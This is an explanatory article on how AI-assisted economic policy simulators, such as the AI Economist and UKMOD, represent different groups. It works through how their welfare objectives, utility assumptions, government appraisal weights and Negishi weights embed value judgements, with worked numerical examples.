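# How economic simulations used for policy design represent social values and different groups of people

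## What an economic simulator for policy consists of

An economic simulator is a computer program in which simulated people, firms or governments respond to a policy, so that analysts can estimate the policy's effects before a government tries it. Public bodies routinely run such programs. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2025) estimates how the British government's Budget decisions change household incomes, and the European Commission's *EUROMOD* does similar work for the EU member states. Researchers have since added AI. In some recent simulations, the simulated people learn how to behave by trial and error. In others, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decides what each person does. Some simulations also include an AI system that searches for the best policy.

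A simulator's evaluation of a policy depends partly on facts about the economy and partly on its builders' decisions about whose gains count, what the simulated people can want and do, and which real people the data describe.

### The parts

Agents are the decision-makers in a simulator. An agent may be a worker, a household, a firm or a whole US state, and each has a model of its behaviour, which can be as simple as "spend nine-tenths of income". The environment is whatever turns the agents' actions into results, such as markets, employers and the tax code. Policy levers are the settings a government could change, such as a tax rate. Some simulators have an objective, a number that a good policy should raise. Data provide the starting population and the real figures that the simulator should reproduce.

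Suppose now that a government raises income tax and pays the revenue back as an equal sum to everyone. Take three people with incomes of £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000. A 20% tax raises £12,000, each person gets £4,000 back, and they end up with £12,000, £20,000 and £28,000. The usual measure of the change is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It adds up the income gaps between all pairs of people and scales the sum by total income:

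$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s income and $N$ is the number of people. In the example, the index falls from 0.222 to 0.178. That is the whole effect if nobody changes their behavior. The four main kinds of simulator differ mostly in whether and how they account for changes in behavior.

### Microsimulation

A microsimulation applies tax and benefit rules to each record in a survey of real households and adds up the results. De Henau, Himmelweit and Reis (2021), in *Modelling Universal Basic Income using UKMOD*, worked through nearly this reform with a free model of the British system. They raised every income tax rate by 3 percentage points, and abolished both the tax-free personal allowance and the lower and upper limits on National Insurance, the contributions that workers pay on earnings. The program then raised the basic income step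 by step until the package cost the state nothing. It stopped at £5,450 a year for a working-age adult, or £4,200 after tax. (The payment was equal only within age groups. Children got 45% of the adult amount and pensioners got more.)

The poorest tenth of households gained 71% on average and the richest tenth lost 10%. Yet 58% of lone mothers lost more than 5% of their income, because the new payments replaced Child Benefit, reduced their means-tested benefits and did not make up for the extra tax. When De Henau and colleagues paid the children's share as Child Benefit, which was untaxed and not counted in the means test, the proportion of lone mothers losing that much fell to 23%, and the adult payment fell by less than £4 a week.

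UKMOD is a static model, which *EUROMOD* defines as one that leaves out people's reactions and holds the make-up of the population fixed. De Henau and colleagues could still measure incentives. They found that the median worker would lose 39% of an extra pound to tax and reduced benefits, up from 34%, but their simulation doesn't account for anyone working less as a result. The model behind *A Universal Basic Income For Brazil* (2021) likewise covers only first-round effects.

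How much this omission matters depends on the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in reported income when the share of an extra pound that a person keeps rises by 1%. If a flat tax rises from 20% to 23%, the share kept falls from 80p to 77p, a drop of 3.75%. For someone who earns £30,000, a static model predicts £900 of new revenue. With an elasticity of 0.25, reported income falls by about 0.9% and the new revenue is about £835; with an elasticity of 1, it is about £641. The equal payment shrinks accordingly, which does the most harm to the people who depend on it most. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) notes that calculated "optimal" tax rates range from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on the elasticity assumed.

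### Agent-based models with fixed rules

In an agent-based model, the modeller writes a rule for each type of agent, and the program lets the agents interact and records the results. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts Thomas Schelling's 1971 model among the early classics. In Schelling's model, agents from two groups move house according to who their neighbours are. Current macroeconomic models are far larger. The model in *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) has millions of agents, including households, firms, banks and a government that taxes and redistributes. Its households and firms forecast by extrapolating from the latest figures.

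In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), a household sets its target spending from a minimum amount, its average past spending and a fraction of its predicted income. Under a rule of that type, households that gain from the tax and the equal payment spend more, those that lose spend less, and both changes affect firms. If the fraction is the same for rich and poor, the two changes largely cancel out in total spending. No household cuts its working hours when tax rises unless the modeller has written a rule that connects hours to tax.

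Rules can also be wrong for particular people. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) uses behavioural settings that are almost all either the same for every country or taken from tables of trade between industries. It sets unemployment benefit at 80% of the last wage everywhere. These choices keep the model simple, but where real benefits are below 80%, the fixed rate makes unemployed people look better off than they are and so understates how much an equal payment would help them.

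Modellers calibrate a simulator by adjusting it until its outputs match real figures they have chosen. The *BeforeIT.jl* model, for example, exactly reproduces a given quarter's GDP, the components of GDP and the sizes of industries. But those totals don't determine how income is distributed between households, which is what an equal payment to every household would change.

### Agents and planners that learn

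Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. For a simulated worker the score is utility, a number for how well off the agent is by its own lights. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small game economy whose workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each worker has the utility

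$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is coins held, $L$ is total labour, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their worth. With $\eta = 0.5$, another 21 coins add 2 units of utility for a worker who has 100 coins and about 1 unit for a worker who has 400.

Utility also determines elasticity. Zheng and colleagues also use a simpler economy, in which a worker with hourly wage $\nu$ has utility equal to income after tax and repayment, minus $c\,l^{\delta}$ for $l$ hours of work. Under a flat tax rate $t$, and taking the repayment as given, the worker adds hours until the after-tax pay for one more hour, $(1-t)\nu$, equals the burden of working it, $c\,\delta\,l^{\delta-1}$. Hours are then proportional to $(1-t)^{1/(\delta-1)}$, so the elasticity is $1/(\delta-1)$. A $\delta$ of 5 gives the 0.25 of the earlier example, and a $\delta$ of 2 gives 1. The size of the payment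 therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the burden of work grows with hours.

In some simulators, the simulated people learn but the policy is fixed in advance. *Deep reinforced learning enables solving rich discrete-choice life cycle models* (2020) simulates people who learn when to work over a lifetime under a reform that pays everyone €500 a month and sets a 40% flat tax. Employment falls under the reform, a result that a static model cannot produce because it holds employment fixed.

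Zheng and colleagues let the government learn too. Their planner, the part of the simulator that sets policy, picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax year. The workers respond, the program splits the revenue equally among them, and the planner is scored on its objective. This is a two-level problem because the planner is looking for the best rates given that workers will respond in their own interest. Economists call this leader-and-follower arrangement a Stackelberg game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes it from a simpler design in which one planner learns and treats the rest of the economy as a fixed environment.

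Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that if both adapt at the same speed, the planner's policy always fits the workers' past behaviour. A common remedy is to use nested loops, with workers adapting quickly in the inner loop and the planner changing slowly in the outer one. Zheng and colleagues staggered the training, so that workers trained under a wide range of random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

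Small features of the environment can determine which policies a simulator is able to evaluate. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes adding a universal payment to TaxAI, an existing reinforcement-learning simulator. A rule for ending runs early kept stopping the runs with universal payments before their longer-term effects could appear. A planner trained under that rule would have had little chance to learn whether the payments worked.

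### Agents that are language models

The modeller can give a language model a written description of a person, called a persona, and ask what that person would do, instead of using a formula and a long training run. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for 100 workers, with earning power drawn from US census survey data. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The language model reads each worker's recent history and chooses how many hours that worker will work. A second language model adjusts the tax brackets once per simulated year, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers.

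The two-level structure and the problem of speed are the same as before. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps, although the short-year runs were also much shorter overall. Opinions can now affect utility. In one version, a worker who is dissatisfied with the tax system loses a fixed amount of utility, so one person can be worse off than another who has the same money, hours, tax and repayment.

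A language-model simulator does not need a planner. The government in *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) follows a fixed rule. It pays every household the same basic income, charges nothing to households with very low finances, and charges double the base rate to those with very high finances.

### Forecasting and recommending

Some simulators only forecast the effects of a policy that someone else has proposed. Others also recommend policies, so they need an objective to rank them by. The UKMOD study only forecasts, and De Henau and colleagues state that they do not mean to argue for or against a basic income. The AI Economist recommends policy, and its planner outputs a tax schedule.

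Researchers can move quickly from simulating an economy to recommending policy. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) first calibrated a model of households and the wider economy, and its forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. They then let a language model use it to compare candidate tax policies. Under an epidemic shock, the policies the language model picked this way gave simulated GDP 10.29% higher than those it picked unaided. The same simulator was used to choose the policies and to evaluate them, so the result shows a gain only within the simulation. Accurate forecasts of totals also don't guarantee good tax advice, because the effect of a tax rise depends on how individuals change their working hours, which the model predicted poorly. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* likewise starts with an automated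 comparison of 24 interventions against job losses from AI and ends by advocating a negative income tax, which is closely related to the tax with an equal payment.

Someone has to decide which outcomes and groups the forecaster reports, so it isn't neutral. De Henau and colleagues calculated their 3-point scheme's effect on child poverty in two ways, and a minister could correctly quote either result. Child poverty falls from 21.0% to 18.2% if the poverty line stays fixed at its old level, but rises to 22.2% if the line moves with the new median income.

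HM Treasury's charts sort households into tenths by income. Such a chart for the UKMOD reform would show large gains at the bottom but would not show the lone mothers separately. The Treasury also leaves out most behavioural effects, and taxes such as employers' National Insurance where it cannot say with confidence who ultimately bears them. It counts income by household to avoid assumptions about how partners share money. That is a fair reason, but an equal payment to each adult can move money from one partner to the other, and household totals do not show this.

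### Where values enter

A simulator's social values are most visible in its objective. In the three-person example, total income is £60,000 before and after the equal payment, so the payment does not raise the score of a planner that maximises GDP, and the planner will reject it if anyone works less. One of the AI Economist's objectives multiplies total income by a measure of equality derived from the Gini index. Under that objective, the equal payment raises the score as long as it shrinks everyone's income by less than about 9%.

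Values also enter through the agents and the data. The planner can count only the wants included in the agents' utility and react only to actions the agents can take. *S²-MAS* (2026) tested simulated households on China's 2018 income tax reform using a sample of 1,060 urban households with positive incomes and no recorded debt, which left out rural families and people in debt. Ordinary household surveys also have gaps. HM Treasury's *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024) lists known faults that include a shortage of high-income households and under-reporting of benefits.

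Tacchetti and colleagues make a similar point about systems that learn directly from people's preferences, where researchers must decide which groups to sample and which welfare function will combine their views. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their own simulator was far from settling such matters, and left simulations that "incorporate different societal values" and represent different parts of society to future work. They also warned that an unrepresentative simulation could, through ignorance or malice, produce biased recommendations, for example if the training data underrepresent some communities and parts of the workforce.

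## How the objective weighs one person's gain against another's

A social welfare function is the formula that turns everyone's outcomes into a planner's score. A person's welfare weight is how much the score rises when that person gets one more coin. Every objective implies a set of welfare weights, even if its designers never wrote any down.

This example compares three policies for four people. Policy A leaves them with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, policy B with 20, 30, 40 and 90, and policy C with 25 each. The example assumes that these figures already allow for every change in behaviour and that nobody disputes them. The policies score as follows.

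| Objective | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 200 | 180 | 100 | A |
| Sum of utilities, $\eta = 0.5$ | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.0 | B |
| Sum of log incomes ($\eta = 1$) | 13.6 | 14.6 | 12.9 | B |
| Priority to the worse off (minus the sum of 1/income) | −0.190 | −0.119 | −0.160 | B |
| Lowest income (maximin) | 10 | 20 | 25 | C |
| Equality times productivity | 67 | 107 | 100 | B |
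| Utility divided by own income, $\eta = 0.5$ | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.28 | C |

Each policy wins somewhere. Policy B wins most often, but that is a feature of these particular numbers and no argument for B.

### Total income and total utility

The simplest objective is $W = \sum_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is person $i$'s income. Everyone has a weight of 1. Policy A scores higher than policy B because the fourth person gets 50 more coins under A, while the other three get 10 fewer each, a total loss of 30.

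Few people think a coin matters equally whoever has it. The usual defence of total income is that when it rises, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But the score rises whether or not anyone pays the compensation. The defence is especially weak for a tax planner, which can share out the gains itself but, as with the equal payment earlier, doesn't score higher for doing so.

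Utilitarians instead add up well-being, $W = \sum_i u_i$. Simulators commonly use the AI Economist's utility function, which economists call isoelastic. Ignoring the effect of work on utility, an extra coin adds $x^{-\eta}$ units of utility for someone with income $x$. With $\eta = 0$, every coin counts the same and the objective is total income again. As $\eta$ approaches 1, the function becomes the logarithm of income, and a 1% rise in income counts the same for everybody. In policy B, the poorest person's next coin then counts 4.5 times as much as the richest person's, because their incomes are 20 and 90.

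Policy A ranks first when $\eta$ is below about 0.32, B ranks first from there to about 6.7, and C ranks first above that. The estimates cited in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* run from 1.0 to 1.5, well inside the range that favours B. The choice would be harder in cases where the thresholds were closer to these estimates.

Adding up utilities also requires a common scale, and simulators usually get one by giving everybody the same utility function. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that when people's functions differ, maximizing total utility can give less to someone who is already worse off. Suppose that one person gets $\ln x$ units of utility from $x$ coins, and that a second person, who has a disability, gets half as much from the same money. If they share 30 coins, total utility is highest when the first person gets 20 and the disabled person gets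 10, because the same money adds less to the disabled person's utility.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. Their objective is $W = \sum_i g(u_i)$, where $g$ rises more and more slowly as utility increases. If $g(u) = -e^{-u}$, the disabled person in the two-person example above gets just under 18 of the 30 coins, compared with 10 under the utilitarian objective.

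When everyone has the same utility function, however, the two views can be impossible to tell apart. If everyone has log utility, then $g(u) = -e^{-u}$ turns the objective into minus the sum of $1/x$, which gives the same rankings as a utilitarian objective with $\eta = 2$. The utilitarian designer believes that money loses its value quickly as people get richer, which evidence could refute. The designer who applies $g$ believes that money loses its value more slowly but that the badly off have a stronger claim, which is a moral view. Their code would be equivalent, so a reader has to look for the designer's reasons to know which belief is behind it.

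Maximin, $W = \min_i u_i$, is the extreme form of giving priority to the worse-off, because it counts only the worst-off person. It ranks policy C above policy B because C raises the lowest income by 5 coins, even though it costs the other three people 85 coins in total. The rule is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, but he meant it for the basic institutions of a society, applied it to goods that include opportunities and self-respect as well as income, and put basic liberties ahead of it. A planner that maximises the lowest income in a simulated year therefore applies only a small part of his theory.

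Maximin also makes the score depend on very little data. If a household appears to be the poorest in a survey only because it forgot to report its benefits, the whole policy is optimized around that mistake.

### Equality times productivity

One objective in the AI Economist multiplies equality by total income, which Zheng and colleagues call productivity. Equality is $1 - \frac{N}{N-1}G$, where $N$ is the number of people and $G$ is the Gini index of their incomes. It is 0 when one person has all the income and 1 when all incomes are the same. Policy A has a Gini index of 0.5, so its equality is one third and its score is 200/3, or about 67.

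The product looks like a compromise between two goals that most people share. Its welfare weights are easier to see after some algebra. Substituting the definition of the Gini index cancels total income from the second term and leaves

$$W = \sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i - x_j|$$

The score is total income minus a charge for every gap between two people. Now rank people from the poorest ($r = 1$) to the richest ($r = N$) and collect the terms for each person. The person at rank $r$ turns out to have a weight of

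$$\frac{2(N-r)}{N-1}$$

With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so the richest person's income can affect the score only through its effects on others, for instance as tax revenue or as payment for their goods. In policy A, destroying 100 of the fourth person's 140 coins and giving nothing to anyone else would leave the score at 67.

The weights depend on rank alone. In policy A, the third person would have the same weight with 21 coins as with 139. This is defensible for someone who thinks standing relative to others is what matters, and in the 1970s Sen proposed a similar formula, average income times one minus the Gini index, as a measure of national income. But the view is much more specific than "balance equality against output" suggests. The objective also ignores how much people work, so it treats two people with 50 coins each as perfectly equal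 even if one of them worked twice as long.

### Dividing utility by income

The other objective in the AI Economist is an average of the workers' utilities, weighted by the inverse of their pre-tax incomes. Karten and colleagues use a similar one for their language-model workers. If $z_i$ is worker $i$'s current pre-tax income, they score a tax policy by

$$W = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

Zheng and colleagues call their income-weighted objective utilitarian, although classical utilitarianism counts a unit of utility equally whoever enjoys it. Their objective favours the poor twice, because an extra coin gives them more utility and because the planner divides each person's utility by income. With the weights held fixed and $\eta = 0.5$, a coin for someone with 10 coins counts about 52 times as much as a coin for someone with 140. In an unweighted sum of utilities, it would count less than 4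 times as much.

Strong priority for the poor is a defensible position, but each weight here changes with the person's own income, so the score can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. Neither paper contains the following calculation, which leaves out tax and the utility lost by working. With $\eta = 0.5$, utility is $(x^{0.5} - 1)/0.5$. A person with 100 coins has 18 units of utility and adds 18/100, or 0.18, to the score. If that person's income rises to 121 coins and nobody else's changes, utility rises to 20 but the contribution falls to 20/121, or about 0.165, which lowers the score.

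A person's contribution to the score, $u(x)/x$, peaks at an income of 4 coins and then falls, so extra income can lower the contribution of poor people as well as rich ones. This is why policy A scores higher than policy B in the last row of the table, even though B gives more to each of the three poorest people. Someone with 10 coins adds more to the score than someone with 20. Giving everybody 4 coins would score 2.0, which is higher than all three policies.

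Including the disutility of work reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example, the score still falls if that disutility is less than about 8.5 units and doesn't change. If the person has to work longer to earn the extra 21 coins, the score falls further. Because the weight depends on pre-tax income, a tax cut or an equal payment that leaves earnings unchanged raises the score, as it should. The perverse effect comes from changes in earnings, which people adjust when a planner changes tax rates. The planner can therefore raise the score by discouraging a high earner from working, even when this brings in no revenue for anyone else.

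One of two obvious repairs is to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, as in a weighted average. Policies A, B and C then score 6.5, 9.2 and 8.0, so B wins and the strange preference for A over B disappears. But rescaling only partly fixes the problem. If one person has 100 coins and the other has 25, raising the richer person to 121 coins now lifts the score slightly, from 10.00 to 10.05. If the other person has 16 coins, the same rise lowers the score from 7.66 to 7.64. The rise shrinks the richer person's weight, so the poorer person's low utility makes up more of the average, and if the gap between them is wide enough, this outweighs the gain.

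The other repair is to set each person's weight in advance, for example at the inverse of their income before the reform. Any gain to anyone then raises the score, but the score of the new income distribution also depends on the old one. In the four-person example, this dependence doesn't change the result, since B scores highest whether the weights come from A's incomes, B's or C's.

A designer who wants an extra coin to count in inverse proportion to the recipient's income can use the sum of log incomes as the objective. Adding up many small gains, each weighted by one over current income, gives the logarithm. Using log incomes avoids the mistake of multiplying the weight by a person's whole level of utility instead of by the gain.

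The choice of objective affects the evaluation of real tax systems as well as invented ones. In Zheng and colleagues' game economy, taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez always scored higher on inverse-income-weighted utility than a stylised version of US federal income tax, but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

### Weights in government appraisal

Governments face the same choice when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposal. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising policies, allows analysts to weight money by the income of the group that gains or loses it:

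$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same sum. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. If a scheme takes £1,000 from a household in the richer group and, after administrative costs, delivers £600 to one in the poorer group, the result is a loss of £400 without weights and a gain of about £1,070 with them. Analysts who use weights have to show both figures; the weighted total alone would hide the £400 loss.

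The Green Book describes the 1.3 as an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses its value to people. The number may be a matter of fact, but giving everyone's utility equal weight in the sum is a utilitarian moral view. Deciding whose utility to include is another moral choice. The Green Book counts only value to residents of the United Kingdom, so everyone else has a weight of zero.

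The Treasury uses 1.3 to compare households today, but its discounting guidance assumes 1.0 when comparing people today with the richer people of the future. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 35 years will be about twice as rich as people today, and a pound for them counts as 50p in this part of the calculation. A pound for a household that is twice as rich as the median today counts as 41p.

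Officials rarely use the weights when they assess regulations. In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) looked at 907 cost-benefit analyses from 2016 to 2020. They found weights in 5 of the 489 British analyses and in none of the 200 American or 218 European Union ones. The sample mostly leaves out tax and public spending, where weights may be more common.

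The five cases also show that results depend on which costs and benefits analysts choose to weight. An assessment of a discount on energy bills gave the poorest tenth of households a weight of 5.3 and the richest tenth 0.3, but Cecot and colleagues found no analysis of who bore the cost. A 2019 assessment of a higher minimum wage compared a weighted gain to workers of £922 million with an unweighted cost to businesses of £709 million. Leaving the cost unweighted treats it as if it fell on people with the median income, which overstates it if the owners are wealthy shareholders and understates it if they are struggling shopkeepers. The assessment also assumed that hardly anyone would lose their job, and welfare weights can't correct for losses left out of the analysis.

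Official support for weights in the United States was brief. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. Febrizio, Hay and Xie note in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the revision begun in April 2023 was the first since 2003. The final version, issued in November 2023, let agencies use a formula like the British one, with an exponent of 1.4, and treat the weighted result as their main estimate. Less than fifteen months later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, which has no guidance on income weights.

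Opponents had argued that the weights expressed one administration's values, not society's, and that weighting is a wasteful way to help the poor. With a weight of 5.3, a project that costs median households £1 and brings the poorest tenth a benefit worth 20p would pass, although giving the poorest tenth the £1 in cash would do them five times as much good. The reply is that the cash transfer may never happen, and its being a better option in theory doesn't help the poor if the actual choice is between the project and nothing.

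Supporters of weights add that an analysis without them isn't neutral either, since it counts every pound equally. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) argues that weights treat everyone's welfare equally, because a dollar of impact then represents the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. The argument about waste applies only weakly to a simulated tax planner, because its policy is itself the cash transfer.

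### Negishi weights in climate models

Some simulators instead use weights to stop the planner from redistributing. Regional climate-economy models divide the world into a dozen or so regions and search for the path of emissions cuts that maximises global welfare. If such a model added up utilities without weights, its solution would first move money from rich regions to poor ones until they were equally well off, which has little to do with the climate.

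Many modellers prevent this with weights named after the economist Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a particular weighted sum of utilities. Each party's weight in that sum is the inverse of its marginal utility, the value to it of one more unit of money:

$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i u(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{u'(x_i^0)}$$

Here $x_i^0$ is what party $i$ has in the market equilibrium. Since richer parties get less utility from an extra dollar, they get larger weights. The two effects cancel exactly, so at the margin a dollar counts the same for every party.

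Suppose two regions have equal populations and log utility, and people consume $40,000 a year in one and $4,000 in the other. Negishi weights count the rich region's utility ten times as heavily as the poor region's. Consider an emissions cut that costs each person in the rich region $1 and saves each person in the poor region 30 cents of climate damage. The cut fails under Negishi weights because 30 cents is less than a dollar, but it passes under equal weights because 30 cents to someone in the poor region is worth as much as $3 to someone in the rich one.

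Negishi weights take the existing income distribution as given, so a different starting distribution can change which policy ranks first. In the four-person example with log utility, policy A ranks first when the weights are based on its own incomes, but policy B ranks first when they are based on policy C's equal incomes.

Elizabeth Stanton (2011), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objected that Negishi weighting holds fixed the present distribution of income between world regions, and that most people who use the models' results have never heard of the procedure. The recommended policy is optimal only if income cannot be redistributed between regions, but readers may think it is the best policy overall.

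Modellers defend the weighted sum as a mathematical device for finding what markets would do, not a judgement about whether the outcome is fair. They add that rich countries do not transfer money on the scale that equal weights would require, so a model that assumed such transfers would be useless for advising on climate policy.

The first part of the defence works for forecasts but fails once a modeller describes the result as the optimal policy, because a reader will then take the weights as a judgement about whose losses matter. The second part concerns feasibility, which a modeller can represent directly by forbidding transfers between regions and keeping the utilities equally weighted. The model's solution would then include the emissions cut in the example without sending any money abroad.

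### What incomes leave out

Every formula in the table gives the same score if two people swap incomes, so the score doesn't depend on who has the 10 coins and who has the 140, or on how they got them. This impartiality is attractive, but it leaves out much of what people disagree about on taxes.

Policy B might raise its revenue through a levy on one ethnic group, which would violate that group's rights. The fourth person might have earned 140 coins through long hours or inherited them, and many people think the source affects what the person deserves to keep. The first person might be poor because an earlier government seized the family's land. Incomes also do not include health, clean air, safety or time with one's children, which count only if the modeller includes them in utility.

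The Green Book discounts future effects on health and life separately, at 1.5% a year. It leaves out the usual adjustment for rising incomes, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer.

An objective that leaves out fairness can lead to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2010) shows that a standard utilitarian objective favours taxing tall people more, because they earn more on average and can't change their height to avoid the tax. By the paper's estimates, a tall person earning $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more than a short person with the same income. One can accept this result or conclude that the objective is missing something.

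Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva took the second course in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016). They drop the requirement that weights come from utilities. Instead, society assigns each person a weight $g_i$ directly, for whatever reasons it finds compelling, and a small reform is an improvement if

$$\sum_i g_i \,\Delta_i > 0$$

where $\Delta_i$ is person $i$'s gain or loss in money. The weight can depend on income, tax paid, family background, or whether someone is able to work. A libertarian would give more weight to people who already pay a lot of tax. Someone whose only concern is poverty would give weight to people below the poverty line and to nobody else. To rule out the height tax, society can put extra weight on whichever group a reform singles out. Because the weights multiply gains and not whole levels of utility, a richer person's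 gain can never lower the score as long as no weight is negative.

The weights fit into the usual formulas for the best tax rate. For a flat tax whose revenue the government pays out equally, the best rate is

$$\tau = \frac{1 - \bar{g}}{1 - \bar{g} + e}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{\sum_i g_i z_i}{\bar{z}\,\sum_i g_i}$$

where $z_i$ is pre-tax income, $\bar{z}$ is its average and $e$ is the elasticity of taxable income. Let policy A's incomes be the pre-tax incomes and let $e$ be 0.25. Equal weights give a tax rate of zero, the same answer as maximising total income. Weights of one over income give 70%. If society decides that the person with 10 coins could work but prefers not to, and gives that person no weight, the rate falls to 57%. The factual assumption matters at least as much, since with an elasticity of 1 the 70% becomes 37%.

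In the same example, if the person with 20 coins belongs to a dispossessed group and society doubles that person's weight, the best tax rate still rounds to 70%. This is because a flat tax with an equal payment to everyone cannot target that person. A planner can act on a welfare weight only if its policies can treat the relevant people differently.

A large reform consists of many small steps, so judging small reforms one at a time also commits society to judgements about large ones. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Itai Sher proved that these judgements contradict one another whenever the weights depart from a utilitarian structure. This may be tolerable for an economist assessing one modest reform, but it is worse for a reinforcement-learning planner, which requires a single consistent score to compare thousands of very different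 policies.

Designers can also express a value by restricting the policies the planner may choose. Zheng and colleagues' planner has to apply the same tax schedule to every worker and cannot observe anyone's skill, so it could not tax height, for example, even if that would raise its score. Such a rule protects equal treatment more reliably than a weight does, because no gain elsewhere can outweigh it. But the rule is not part of the objective, so anyone who reads only the formula for social welfare will miss it.

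## How a learned tax policy changes with its objective and its population

Zheng and colleagues trained the AI Economist's planner on two objectives and six arrangements of workers and resources. Their results show how the recommended tax depends on what the designer counts as a good outcome and on who lives in the simulated economy and where.

### The game economy

Four or ten workers live on a square grid. Wood and stone appear on certain cells, and workers collect them by walking there. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, earning 10 to 30 coins depending on skill. Workers can also sell materials to one another for up to 10 coins a unit. Each action takes the same amount of labour whoever performs it.

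The workers' skills are drawn from a Pareto distribution cut off at a maximum, so most workers have low skill and a few have very high skill. During training the workers learned to specialise. Those with low building skill gathered and sold materials, and those with high building skill bought materials and built with them.

In the Open-Quadrant map, one quarter has wood, one has stone, one has both and one has neither. Workers of similar skill start in the same quarter, with the most skilled in the empty one, but passages connect the quarters. In Split-World, water that nobody can cross divides the map. The upper half has wood and stone, but the lower half has only stone, so workers there have to buy any wood they use. The four versions of Split-World all have ten workers and differ in who starts in the upper half. One version puts the three most skilled workers there, another the three least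 skilled, and another two from the middle of the skill ranking.

Each run lasts ten tax years, and the planner sets the rates for seven tax brackets in steps of 5 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues adjusted workers' skills, the effort that work takes and the shape of the utility function until four workers' incomes under a version of the US federal income tax roughly matched American incomes in 2018. This match is weak evidence of realism, because many economies could produce the same spread of incomes and still respond differently to a new tax.

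### The check against Saez's formula

The workers first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, then for another billion with them. When the planner began optimising too early, it failed to improve, partly because it was learning from workers who had not yet found sensible responses to taxes.

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues used their simpler economy, where 100 workers each choose their hours once and do not trade. Saez's formula gives the theoretically best taxes there. It extends the flat-tax formula of the previous section to each level of income $z$:

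$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e}$$

$G(z)$ is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than $z$, with weights scaled to average 1 across everyone. As before, $e$ is the elasticity. The term $a(z)$ is large when many people earn about $z$ and few earn more. In that case, a higher rate at $z$ discourages many people from earning more but collects extra tax from few.

The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. The US schedule and a no-tax economy both did substantially worse. The check shows that the training can find the best policy when that policy is known from theory. It isn't known for the economy with trade, so Zheng and colleagues could only show that the planner beat the alternatives they tried in that economy.

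### The gains and the schedule behind them

The learned taxes scored higher than Saez's on both objectives. The gains on the Open-Quadrant map were as follows.

| Objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weighted by inverse income | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The planner also had the highest average score in every Split-World version, although in one its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

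The percentage gains in the table's two rows aren't comparable. A 12% rise in equality times productivity is equivalent, under the planner's objective, to 12% more total income with equality unchanged. The percentage gain in weighted utility can't be interpreted this way because it depends on where the utility scale's zero point is set. Suppose one policy scores 100 and another 108. Adding 100 units to everyone's utility under both policies wouldn't change anyone's behaviour or how they rank the policies, but it would cut the gain from 8% to 4%. Both gains were smaller with ten workers than with four, and the experiment can't show how large they would be in a population of millions.

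With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. Transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46% larger than under the other tax systems, and equality was at least 9% higher. Neither of the planner's two objectives penalized setting a higher marginal rate for middle earners than for some higher earners, which many voters would consider unfair.

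A tax schedule whose rates fall as income rises also benefits people who can choose when they earn. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 160 coins in tax, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second pays 96. The simulated high earners learned to shift income between years this way, but not under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner's taxes still raised the most revenue.

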